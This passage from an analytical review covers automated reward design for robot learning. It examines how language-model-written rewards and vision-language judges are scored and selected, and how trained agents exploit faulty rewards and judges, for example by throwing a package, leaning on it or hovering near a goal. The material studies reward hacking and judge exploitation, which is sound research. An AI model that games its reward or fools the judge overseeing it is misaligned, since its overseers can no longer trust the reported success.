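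Cutting the holding reward could not have corrected the ranking of this pair. With the third revision's weights, the same totals give the success between −0.41 and −0.33 per step and the failure at least −0.05. Yet the second revision looks much better than the first draft, since it rewards holding the cube on the floor only about a fifth as much as holding it at 20 cm. The paper also prints the second revision as CARD's result after two rounds. The algorithm ends with a rewrite, so it never runs the test on the function it returns. If the reported success on this task came from that function, the test had raised a false alarm.

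### What averaging per step hides

Sun and colleagues divide the total reward by the number of steps because success often ends an episode early, so a long failure can collect more reward than a short success. But the agent is trained to maximise the total, so it can still learn to fail when a longer episode earns more.

The agent that walked in circles in the key-and-door task shows the problem. On the assumptions used earlier, an agent that moves forward on 71% of its steps gets a higher discounted total by circling until time runs out than by reaching the goal at step 40. But the undiscounted average reward per step is 0.038 for finishing and only 0.014 for circling, so this reward would pass the ranking test even if the record contained an episode of circling.

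The 80% threshold can also miss an exploit. Suppose one in ten failed episodes uses an exploit that scores higher than every success, while all other failures score lower than every success. Successes then score higher in 90% of the comparisons, so the reward function passes, even though training would push the agent towards the exploit.

GPT-4 can also satisfy the test by adding a large bonus for completing the task. It did this on a task where the arm has to unlock a door, after receiving feedback about episodes that the reward had ranked in the wrong order, and the success rate rose considerably. A completion bonus is often a good addition, but it can make recorded successes score above failures without removing a reward elsewhere in the code that can be collected repeatedly.

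### Correlation between reward and success

In an unreviewed project for a Stanford reinforcement-learning course, students measured agreement by running 100 episodes of each trained policy and calculating the correlation between an episode's total reward and whether it succeeded. The project's footer is dated 2025, but the students probably wrote it in 2026, because they cite a paper from July 2025, after that spring's course had ended.

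They used two simulated tasks. In PickAndPlace an arm carries a block to a target, and in Slide it pushes an object so that it slides to one. GPT-4o wrote a reward once for each task and then revised it in a loop modelled on Eureka. The students also tried three remedies for exploits:

- The agent receives the lowest of three generated rewards at each step, so an exploit has to fool all three.
- The reward includes penalties for large or jerky movements and other signs of rough handling.
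- Training pulls the policy towards a reference policy that learned from the sparse success reward.

| Reward or remedy | PickAndPlace success | PickAndPlace correlation | Slide success | Slide correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 37% | 0.88 | 14% | 0.28 |
| Revised | 52% | 0.96 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Lowest of three | 4% | 0.97 | 52% | 0.79 |
| Physical penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 62% | 0.82 |
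| Pull towards reference | 93% | 0.72 | 58% | 0.87 |

On Slide, revising a weak one-shot reward greatly raised both success and the correlation. The one-shot reward was the negative distance to the target minus a small penalty for effort, with no bonus for success. An object that stopped just outside the 5 cm target zone therefore received almost as much reward as one that stopped just inside. The students report no repeated training runs, so one lucky or unlucky run could account for part of the difference.

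The low correlation doesn't prove that the first agent had found an exploit. Targets differ from episode to episode, and a nearby target gives a higher total under this reward whether or not the object reaches it. The students also calculated each correlation on a different policy's episodes. Scoring both rewards on the same episodes would have shown more clearly how much of the change came from the code.

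On PickAndPlace, the one-shot reward was 1 when the block was within 5 cm of the target and minus the distance between them otherwise. The benchmark uses the same 5 cm test for success, so the correlation of 0.88 comes partly from comparing that test with itself.

A reward can correlate strongly with success and still teach the agent very little. The lowest-of-three reward had a correlation of 0.97 with success, but the agent succeeded in only four of 100 episodes. With so few successes, a correlation that high means that those four scored far above the rest, and the reward gave the agent too little help to succeed more often. The physical penalties had the same result on this task, and the students think the penalties discouraged the movements needed for grasping.

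The most successful policy had the lowest correlation of the five. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If the average rewards of successes and failures differ by d standard deviations, and rewards vary equally within each group, the correlation at a success rate of p is

$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

The revised reward's correlation of 0.96 at a 52% success rate corresponds to a separation (d) of about 6.9 between successful and failed episodes. With the same separation, a policy that succeeds 93% of the time would have a correlation of 0.87, so the higher success rate alone accounts for over a third of the fall to 0.72. Rewards may also have varied more among successful episodes, for instance because the arm took longer in some than in others.

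The 93% policy also moved less smoothly. The share of steps with abrupt changes in movement rose from 24% to 58%, and neither the success rate nor the correlation measures this.

### Ranking more than success and failure

Success is a coarse label, since it treats a near miss and a crash as equal failures. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward's ranking of whole episodes with a person's ranking. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, P, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, Q. When there are no ties, it equals

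$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The score is 1 if the reward ranks every pair of options as a person would, and −1 if it reverses every pair. In one example, a reward function gives a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

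A single reversed pair can matter a great deal. If those were the only policies the car could learn, it would still learn to drive safely. But if it could not get its crash rate below 10%, the reward would favour driving over staying parked. The coefficient is the same in both cases because it does not depend on which policies training can reach.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged for endless tasks, as long as the two sides of every comparison start from the same distribution of states. If the starting distributions differ, shaping can reverse which side ranks higher. Shaping can also change a raw correlation computed across episodes with different starting positions.

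They also asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game. Participants picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and the ranked episodes, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the game's own score instead of a real expert, so the result shows how useful the coefficient is when the ranking is sound.

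In that game, coefficients from 12 episodes had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200. A harder task may need many more than 12 episodes. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter candidate rewards for a racing game, with a vision-language model supplying the preferences. In a later test with up to 400 preferences, the coefficient did not predict which trained agents the model would prefer until the dataset was large enough. The main experiments collected only 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably had little effect in them.

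### When the best reward changes during training

Ranking recorded episodes gives each reward function one fixed score, but a function's usefulness can depend on how skilled the agent already is. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RHYVE* by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward and comparing the copies on a common measure of success. Their main task was a simulated robot arm working with a cabinet, and they compared three candidate rewards at a time.

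Early in training, one reward usually came first, but the winner changed too often between repeated trials for the result to count as reliable. Later, the other two rewards came first. At checkpoint 1,500, one of them usually won in trials of 50 and 100 updates and the other in trials of 400 updates, and all three results passed the paper's reliability check. At checkpoint 2,000, no result passed. The winner therefore depended on the length of the trial as well as the agent's skill.

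With rewards written by language models, the winner also changed during training, at a rate of 87.5% in one group of candidates and 50% in another. In both groups, and with the hand-designed rewards, starting with an easier reward and then switching gave higher average peak success than using one reward throughout. For the hand-designed rewards, the difference (0.39 versus 0.21) was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Wu and colleagues have little evidence from other tasks, because every method reached the maximum on one and none achieved meaningful success on another.

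The rewards that did best early in training were not reported to be exploits. Still, a reward for holding a cube helps a robot arm that cannot yet grasp, but can hold it back once it is ready to lift. A loop that judges candidate rewards after a short trial may therefore keep one with a fault that only affects a more skilled agent.

### Exploits that no agent has found yet

A ranking test covers only behaviour that appears in the record. If no earlier agent hovered beside the object, the test cannot show that a new reward scores hovering higher than lifting. An agent trained on that reward may still learn to hover quickly.

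Muslimani and colleagues warn that checking episodes from only one part of the environment can miss a fault elsewhere, and they recommend collecting varied behaviour. Their comparison of 12 episodes with 1,200 doesn't test this, because both sets came from the same kind of partly trained agents. According to their appendix, those agents had learned from the game's own score, so their training gave them no incentive to exploit the rewards under test.

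*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards with the same coefficient, using episodes from agents trained on the true reward. Such episodes can show whether a learned reward tracks progress on the task. They are unlikely to reveal exploits, because the agents' training does not reward them for finding ways around the task.

CARD partly deals with this by adding episodes from each newly trained agent to the record, so an exploit found in one round can count against the reward in the next. But CARD doesn't train an agent on a function that fails the test, so that function adds no episodes. In the cube example, both tested revisions failed, so the record contained only the first agent's episodes.

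People can fill some of the gaps in a set of test episodes by adding ones that no agent has produced, such as an episode in which an arm holds the cube on the floor until time runs out, but this catches only the exploits that someone has thought of. The test should compare total discounted rewards, since a per-step average can hide an incentive to prolong the episode.

More episodes don't help when the labels are wrong. If the hip-dragging run is labelled a success, reward code does better on the ranking test when it gives dragging the hip a higher reward than a careful attempt that falls short.

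## Experiments that judge behaviour separately from success

A success test can't detect that a robot passed it by dragging its hip along the ground. In one version of Eureka, a person watched the robot between rounds and commented on how it moved. Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model for this in a system called the Reward Design Agent (RDA), and scored success and instruction-following separately.

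### How RDA revises a reward

GPT-5, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, first splits the instruction into subtasks, usually five to ten. It then writes several reward functions, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on each. For every policy, GPT-5 examines three episodes as a series of still images, alongside the values of the reward terms. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why. It is instructed to look for unintended behaviour, such as a robot crawling when it should walk.

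The system keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest average subtask score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, then revises the code to address the failures it described. A search lasts five rounds, and each round trains policies on four reward functions for tabletop tasks or eight for humanoid tasks, for a total of 20 or 40. One humanoid search takes 240 to 360 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

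Lee and colleagues compared RDA with their own version of Eureka, which used the same GPT-5 model, instructions and training budget. In that version, GPT-5 receives the success rate and the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term, but no images. Both systems prompt GPT-5 to write a reward that makes success likely, but only RDA also prompts it to consider how the robot moved.

After the search, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, watches videos of the final policies and rates how well each one follows the instruction, from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale this score to between 0 and 1 to get the instruction rating. The success rate comes from the benchmark's own test. The two scores overlap because, under the rating guide, a video can get a 4 or 5 only if the robot achieves the goal.

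### Two scores on sixteen tasks

The table gives averages over 12 tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes or plugging in a charger, and four tasks for a simulated humanoid. Each method used three training seeds per task.

| Measure | RDA | Eureka | Human-written dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: instruction rating | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Tabletop: success rate | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
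| Humanoid: instruction rating | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Humanoid: success rate | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives the human-written humanoid rewards a rating of 0.25 and a success rate of 0.08. The table uses 0.16 and 0.05 instead, because those figures match the paper's results for the individual tasks.

RDA and Eureka, the two automated methods, received identical ratings on six of the 12 tabletop tasks. RDA's lead comes from two tasks, and Eureka was slightly ahead on the other ten combined. In one of the two, PlugCharger, the arm has to push a charger into a socket. RDA's policies succeeded in 67% of episodes and Eureka's in none, so the difference in rating (1.00 for RDA against 0.33) mostly reflects whether the robot finished the task.

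The other is LiftPegUpright, where the arm has to stand a peg on end. Both methods succeeded every time, but RDA's policies were rated 1.00 and Eureka's only 0.46. This is the only tabletop task with a large gap in rating that a difference in success can't explain. The human-written reward scored 0.96, so following the instruction wasn't especially hard. Lee and colleagues don't describe what Eureka's robot did with the peg.

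The humanoid results are more uneven.

| Humanoid task | RDA rating | Eureka rating | RDA success | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Go through a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The package task gives the clearest evidence for RDA. Both methods almost always delivered the package, so the ratings differ mainly because of how they delivered it.

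### Pushing a package

In the short form of the instruction, the humanoid must walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. A longer form in the appendix adds requirements for both hands on the package, a smooth push and a balanced posture. The benchmark's test checks only whether the package is within 10 cm of the target.

RDA's policies passed that test every time by the second round, but their instruction rating started at 0.30. The robot was leaning its torso against the box to move it. Success rates alone would have given no reason to change this reward.

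In the example that Lee and colleagues print, GPT-5 noticed the leaning and gave the subtask about hand placement half marks. It concluded that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands. Its revision added a gate that multiplies the reward for forward motion by a contact score:

$$r_{\text{forward}} = (1-e^{-v})\times\min(c_{\text{left}},\,c_{\text{right}})$$

Here v is the speed of the box towards the goal, or zero if the box moves away, and the two values of c are scores for the position of each hand. The printed first draft already had a gate, but it used the average of the two scores, so a robot with one hand perfectly placed and the other far away could still get half of the reward. Using the smaller score reduces that reward to almost nothing. GPT-5 put the same gate on the reward for getting the box closer to the goal.

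By the fourth or fifth round, the rating had risen to 0.68 and success was still 1.0. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package, and its rating was 0.28.

The new gate is imperfect because it measures how close the hands are to the box, not whether they touch it. Each score is roughly exp(−5d), where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face. Two palms resting on that face, each 20 cm from the centre, would score about 0.36, while two hands hovering 5 cm behind the centre would score about 0.77. The reward code would not catch a robot that exploited this, though the video analysis could.

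The first draft also has a problem that a video would not easily reveal. Success ends the episode and gives a single bonus of 8. At the discount factor of 0.98 used for these tasks, that is worth the same as

$$8\times(1-0.98)=0.16$$

per step forever. A robot standing upright next to a box that isn't rotating already gets 0.20 per step, so this reward pays more for never finishing.

The printed video analysis describes behaviour that fits such an incentive. The robot pushed the box very close to the target by step 312, then stayed pressed against it until the episode ended without success at step 499. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement. That may be right, since the analysis names different reward terms from those in the printed draft and so seems to come from another candidate. But a robot that earns more by waiting would look much the same on video, so telling the two explanations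 apart requires calculating from the code whether waiting pays more.

The same draft rewards the robot for keeping its pelvis near a height of 1.65 metres, which is plausible for the head of a standing humanoid but not for the pelvis. With the pelvis at 1 metre, the term is practically zero, so it gives practically no more reward for standing than for crouching. GPT-5 did report a crouch in its analysis, but it was prompted to make one modification at a time and addressed the hands instead.

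### What the video analysis contributed

RDA differs from Eureka in several ways, so Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts one at a time. They averaged the results over PlugCharger and the package task.

| System | Instruction rating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus starting each round from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

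Video analysis made by far the largest difference, raising the rating from 0.35 to 0.82. The rating depends partly on success, which also rose a great deal, so the gain doesn't measure only how much better the robots followed instructions once GPT-5 could see them. In the results for each task, PlugCharger accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total gain in rating from Eureka to full RDA. Eureka's policies never plugged in the charger, so most of the improvement on that task came from doing it at all.

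Video analysis can help with that too. In the printed PlugCharger example, the arm grasped the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered in front of it until the episode ended. GPT-5 pointed out that the reward had almost stopped increasing near the socket, which left little incentive to push the charger in. Its revised code included a term that rises sharply over the last centimetre.

The ablation doesn't show which part of the video analysis mattered. RDA uses the video scores both to guide revision and to choose which candidate to keep, so adding them probably changed the selection score as well as the feedback. GPT-5 was also explicitly asked to look for unintended behaviour. A fairer comparison would ask Eureka to do the same and to check its own code for ways to succeed without following the instruction.

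It is doubtful that the subtasks help. The ablation lists a success rate of 1.00 for full RDA, but the results for the separate tasks are 0.67 on PlugCharger and 1.00 on the package task. These average 0.83, the same as the version without subtasks.

The number of candidates mattered almost as much as the video analysis. RDA reached a rating of 0.46 and a success rate of 0.20 with one reward function per round, compared with 0.84 and 1.00 with eight. The single-candidate version had a higher rating than Eureka but succeeded less often, which suggests that video analysis helps even without selection. But most of RDA's performance seems to depend on training many policies and keeping the best.

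### Is throwing the package an exploit?

The benchmark counts throwing the package as a success. In the environment code that GPT-5 received, the success test checks only the box's horizontal position and ends the episode as soon as the box is close enough to the target. It does not check height or speed, so a box flying over the target would pass. The box is also very light for its size, measuring 80 cm on each side with a mass of about 2.6 kg, based on the density set in the code. It contains nothing that can break. Throwing is therefore a sensible solution for a robot that only has to get this box to a target about two metres away.

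However, the instruction rules out throwing, because it asks the robot to maintain contact and push. Eureka's GPT-5 received that instruction too. If its reward code gave high reward for a throw, the code rewarded something other than the task described, so the throw was an exploit. This case is clearer than that of the robot that opened a cabinet by the edge of the door, because that robot's instruction didn't say how to open the cabinet.

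Pushing with the torso is harder to classify. A robot that leans on the box from behind maintains contact and pushes, so it satisfies the short instruction and violates only the longer one, which mentions both hands. The low rating of 0.30 may therefore depend on a detail that another researcher would have left out. HumanoidBench, the source of the four humanoid tasks, has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them based on the benchmark's task definitions. But requiring both hands was a choice about how the robot should move, and the success test has no such requirement.

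A robot can use an unexpected method without exploiting its reward. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm to place a bowl on a plate. Every demonstration showed the arm grasping the bowl from the left. After further training, in which a vision-language model classified attempts as successes or failures, the arm approached from the right and its success rate rose from 52% to 83%. The instruction didn't specify a side, so the change wasn't an exploit. A judge that compared the arm's behaviour with the demonstrations instead of the instruction might have marked the new approach as a failure.

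### How reliable are the ratings?

The basketball result is the strongest reason for caution. RDA's policies never scored a basket, yet GPT-4.1 gave them a perfect rating. Lee and colleagues' rating guide allows at most 3 out of 5 for a robot that fails to achieve the goal. They observed that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it.

The basketball task accounts for more than half of RDA's lead in average rating on the humanoid tasks. Without it, the averages are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka. If RDA's basketball policies had been rated 3 (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), its average over all four tasks would be about 0.58 instead of 0.70, and its lead would be 0.11 instead of 0.23. Eureka's lead in success is just as fragile, because most of it comes from a basketball success rate of 0.33, which may be one successful seed out of three.

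PlugCharger has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. RDA's policies failed in a third of episodes but got a perfect rating. The test requires the charger to be within 5 mm of its final position, and GPT-4.1 may not be able to tell from a video whether it is. GPT-4.1 had only the images, without the reward values that GPT-5 had during the search.

The printed ratings also don't match the description of how the researchers produced them. Each task should have 60 ratings per method, from three seeds, five videos per seed and four ratings per video. According to the paper, the researchers divided the average by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but several scores are 0.00 or 0.04. All 64 scores in the charts are also, after rounding, multiples of 1/24. Sixty ratings on a five-point scale would almost never produce that pattern, but six ratings or 24 yes-or-no verdicts would.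 The averages may come from fewer or coarser judgements than the paper describes.

Even if every rating is sound, the comparison covers only 16 tasks. RDA had the higher rating on seven, Eureka on three, and six were tied. If the two methods were equally good, the ten untied tasks would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. This calculation ignores the size of the differences, some of which are large, but the paper gives no error bars for judging them.

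Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-5, which designed the rewards, to reduce bias. This is better than having GPT-5 grade its own work, but both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes, such as treating a confident approach to the basket as a completed layup. The comparison also favours RDA. Its search selects rewards using a vision-language model's judgement of the robot's behaviour, while Eureka's search received only numbers, and the final rating is also a vision-language model's judgement.

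The appendix contains no human ratings of behaviour. One chart caption mentions "human-coded evaluation", but this seems to mean success tests that people coded, not people watching videos. The best human evidence on this kind of question is still that viewers in the Eureka study preferred the runner shaped by a person's comments, which doesn't show that a vision-language model notices the same things as people.

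A few people could check GPT-4.1's judgements directly by rating the videos without knowing which method had produced which. Three seeds, five videos per seed, two methods and 16 tasks make only 480 videos. The ratings would show how often GPT-4.1 agrees with human judgement and whether its errors favour RDA. The package videos would be a good place to start, because anyone should be able to tell a push from a throw.

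Lee and colleagues mention other systems that rely on visual judges. *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge episodes in an automated reward-writing loop. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tested its filter against the model's own preferences, so the result measures the filter's agreement with the model, not with human drivers.

### When training exploits the judge

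A visual judge that is accurate at first can become less so as training changes the behaviour it evaluates. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training a simulated robot arm with only a vision-language model's verdicts as the reward, while the simulator separately recorded whether each attempt had succeeded.

The judge worked well for about 300 updates. True success rose from roughly 55% to 70%, and the judge accepted about 98% of true successes. But its false-positive rate, the share of failures it accepted, climbed from about 8% to 30%. True success then stopped improving and eventually fell, while the share of all attempts the judge accepted stayed high.

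The judge's own figures can hide such a decline. If the true success rate is s and the judge accepts a fraction f of failures, the share of attempts it accepts is

$$0.98\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

With s at 0.70 and f at 0.30, the judge accepts about 78% of attempts. Suppose s then falls to 0.60 while f doubles to 0.60. The judge now accepts about 83%, so the policy appears to have improved. (The second pair of numbers is hypothetical.)

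A judge can be too strict. In another run, Zhang and colleagues used a judge that accepted only 10% to 20% of failures but also rejected about a quarter of real successes. The policy's true success rate stayed around 50% because the judge withheld reward from too many good attempts.

Training can still improve a policy when the judge is imperfect. In a different experiment on the same group of tasks, training with the true success signal raised a policy's success rate from 82.7% to 94.6%, and training with a large vision-language model's verdicts raised it to 90.4%. On a task where a robot arm puts a carrot on a plate, success rose by 13.8 percentage points when training used the majority of five verdicts, compared with 6.9 points when it used one.

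Repeated votes remove only the errors that vary from one vote to the next. If a model consistently mistakes a near miss for a success, all five votes will be wrong. RDA's final rating has the same limitation, since GPT-4.1 judges each video four times. Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a judge on artificial failures made by editing successful attempts. The judge learned to recognise the visual style of the edited videos instead of what had gone wrong in them, and the team abandoned it.

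RDA optimises against its judge much less. In a humanoid search, GPT-5 assesses 120 episodes, three from each of 40 policies. By comparison, 300 updates at the batch size that Zhang and colleagues give for their other training runs would use about 77,000 verdicts. RDA's policies also train on the reward code, not on the judge's score, so they can't learn directly which movements GPT-5 scores too highly. Such a movement first has to arise under one of the generated rewards, and the search then has to keep that reward.

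More rounds and candidates would give the search more chances to find such a behaviour. The simulator recorded which attempts had succeeded, so Zhang and colleagues could see when their judge stopped being useful. RDA has no equivalent record of whether a robot followed the instruction, so people would need to rate a sample of videos from each round to notice if GPT-5's scores drifted away from their own.

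## Whether automated search selects for exploits its score cannot see

Training isn't the only process that can find the errors in a judge or a success test. A search over reward code optimises twice, because the agent maximises the reward and the search then maximises the selection score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds 14 reward-design methods in one framework, writes the outer problem as

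$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

Here R is the reward code, A(R) is the policy that training produces from it, and F is the selection score. Anything F leaves out, such as whether the robot followed the instruction, does not directly affect which code the search selects.

### How an exploit can spread

A search tends to drop exploits that lower the selection score, such as walking in circles in the grid worlds, and to favour those that raise it. An exploit that leaves the score unchanged survives or disappears by chance.

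A small change to the package task could produce an exploit that raises the score. The task's success test gives the same credit for pushing and throwing. Suppose the score also rewarded speed, giving 1 − t/500 for a delivery at step t. A robot that pushed the package to the target in 300 steps would score 0.40, and one that threw it there in 60 would score 0.88. The search would select the reward code that trained the robot to throw.

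Even a modest score advantage matters when there are many candidates. Suppose 4 of 16 candidates contain an exploit and the scores otherwise follow a normal distribution. If the exploit has no effect on the score, the top-scoring candidate contains it 25% of the time. That share falls to about 4% if the exploit lowers the score by one standard deviation and rises to about 67% if it raises the score by the same amount.

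In Eureka, the next 16 candidates all start from the winner's code. If 4 of the current 16 contain an exploit and one of them wins, the exploit can spread to all 16 in the next round, provided the language model doesn't remove it while rewriting. Even an exploit with no effect on the score has a 25% chance of spreading this way and a 75% chance of vanishing. A single search that ends with an exploit is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it.

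Later rounds of rewriting may remove fewer exploits. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most generated rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Lowering the weight of a faulty term can make the term harmless, but it stays in the code, and a later revision can raise the weight again.

### The best of 16 candidates

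Choosing the highest score also favours candidates that the score happens to overrate. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

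$$1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.5$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead over the mean. About 1.25 of that lead is true quality, and the other 1.25 is error. Selecting with an error-free score would have yielded a candidate whose quality was 1.77 above the mean. The search therefore gets about 70% of the available improvement, but the score makes that improvement look twice as large as it is.

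More candidates increase both parts of the winner's expected score. With 400 independent candidates, the number Eureka can produce for one task, that score would be about 4.2, of which 2.1 would be error. Eureka's candidates aren't independent, because later ones build on earlier winners, so this is only a rough guide.

An accurate score greatly reduces the problem. If the standard deviation of the score's error is a quarter of the standard deviation of quality, error makes up only about 6% of the winner's lead.

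Errors that are correlated across candidates can make selection more or less accurate. Suppose half of the variance in the error comes from something that affects all 16 candidates equally, such as a judge that scores every robot too high that day. That part can't change the ranking, so the winner's expected quality rises from 1.25 to 1.44. But if the judge scores only robots that throw too high, every reward that teaches throwing gets a higher score than it should and is more likely to be selected.

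Researchers can tell these errors apart by training a new policy on the winning reward code. If the high score came from a lucky training run, the new policy will usually score lower. In the example, the expected score falls from 2.5 to 1.25. If the high score came from a judge that overrates throwing, the new policy will probably throw too and be overrated again.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tested rewards found by their system, LEARN-Opt, on random seeds that the search had not used. They ran ten searches on each of five simulated tasks, always using the same seed for training. Then they trained new policies on each final reward, using the original seed and four new ones. In a task where an arm opens a cabinet, the drawer was open far enough on 36% of steps with the original seed and 15% with the new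 ones. The average speed of the four-legged Ant was 6.27 with the original seed and 5.30 with the new ones.

The results varied widely between searches, and the researchers' version of Eureka didn't show the same drop. On the Ant task, it averaged 5.28 with the original seed and 5.55 with the new ones. Selection can therefore inflate a score through luck, but not always by a measurable amount. These figures don't measure whether an agent found an exploit.

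### Where the selection score comes from

Cardenoso and Caarls point out that Eureka's selection score relies on a metric that someone defined in advance. Eureka can only search for rewards that raise that metric. At least seven of the 14 methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also rank candidates by a benchmark's score. These systems automate the writing of rewards, but a person still chooses what to measure and may leave something out.

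LEARN-Opt instead has a language model write three evaluation programs from a description of the robot and the task, and these programs vote on the best candidate. When Cardenoso and Caarls replaced them with human-defined metrics, Ant's average speed on the original seed rose from 6.27 to 8.12, and a simulated quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.64 to 0.35. The result on the cabinet task hardly changed.

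The human metrics had an advantage in this comparison because they were also used for the final grading. For Ant and the humanoid, the metric was average forward speed, which doesn't distinguish running from hopping. The experiment therefore shows how well search guided by the model-written metrics scored on the human ones, but it doesn't test whether either kind would reject a bad gait.

In *PCGRLLM*, Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a reliable score with a language model's judgement. A model writes rewards for an agent that builds small dungeon levels to match a story, such as one in which the player must pass a bat to reach a key. A pathfinding program can test whether a level meets the requirement. The search uses the score to choose which earlier reward to revise. It organises attempts either as a branching tree or as a graph that also combines ideas from the best ones.

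| Search | Source of the score | One-shot result | Result with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Pathfinding program | 0.001 | 0.163 |
| Tree | Language model | 0.261 | 0.050 |
| Graph | Pathfinding program | 0.053 | 0.142 |
| Graph | Language model | 0.125 | 0.069 |

Results improved when the search used the pathfinding score and got worse when it used the model's own score. Baek and colleagues conclude that the model's inaccurate scores led the search towards worse rewards. But the one-shot results come before any selection, so the choice of score can't explain why one tree search started at 0.261 and the other at 0.001. That gap is larger than any improvement, and part of the fall from 0.261 may be a return to more typical results.

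The final results alone still favour the pathfinding program, by 0.113 for the tree and 0.073 for the graph. With five seeds per condition, those differences could be due to chance, since comparable runs elsewhere in the paper had standard deviations of about 0.2. Even a real decline wouldn't prove that the search had selected for exploits, because a model that scored levels almost at random would also choose poor rewards, even if no level exploited a flaw in its scoring.

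Scores that people write can also miss serious flaws. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 learned humanoid policies got more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's arm scored well even though it pressed with over 3 kilonewtons of force at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

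These cases show that the scores can reward bad behaviour, but not that selection made such behaviour more common. The two raters, both co-authors, gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 humanoid ratings, so policies with low scores must have looked unnatural too. The paper hypothesises that stronger searches will widen the gap between score and naturalness.

### People who revise rewards by hand

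People also try a reward, look at the result and change the code. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, doing this for an hour. The task was a small grid game in which the agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true score counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

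Each participant set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average and submitted one. For 53% of participants, the best policy under the submitted reward failed to match the best true score in at least one layout of the game. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stay by the water and drink forever.

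This was a repeating reward, like the one for walking in circles, and people kept it even though they could see how their agents performed. They may have done so partly because they tested too few layouts. Food and water were placed in two different corners, chosen at random for each new agent, and the layouts with them in opposite corners were harder. If all 12 arrangements were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing a hard one. In the easier layouts, 83% of the submitted rewards worked.

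The participants' reasoning also contributed. Most (83%) ranked the conditions by how good each was and assigned rewards in that order. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which is what makes standing by the water yield so much reward.

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward to a particular learning setup. They counted a participant as overfitting if any reward the participant had rejected did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is generous because someone who rejected three rewards had nine chances to meet it.

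Their computational test provides stronger evidence. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by the true score of the agents that learned from them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. With one function, the total score over training was about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. An automated search that tests every candidate with a single setup could easily choose a reward function that works only with that setup.

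The study shows that trial and error can leave exploits in place, but it doesn't show that trial and error selects for them. Showing that would require comparing the share of faulty reward functions among all those people tried with the share among those they submitted. The data are public, and Muslimani and colleagues already used reward functions from them in their own study, so other researchers could make this comparison without training new agents.

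### Searches that optimise programs directly

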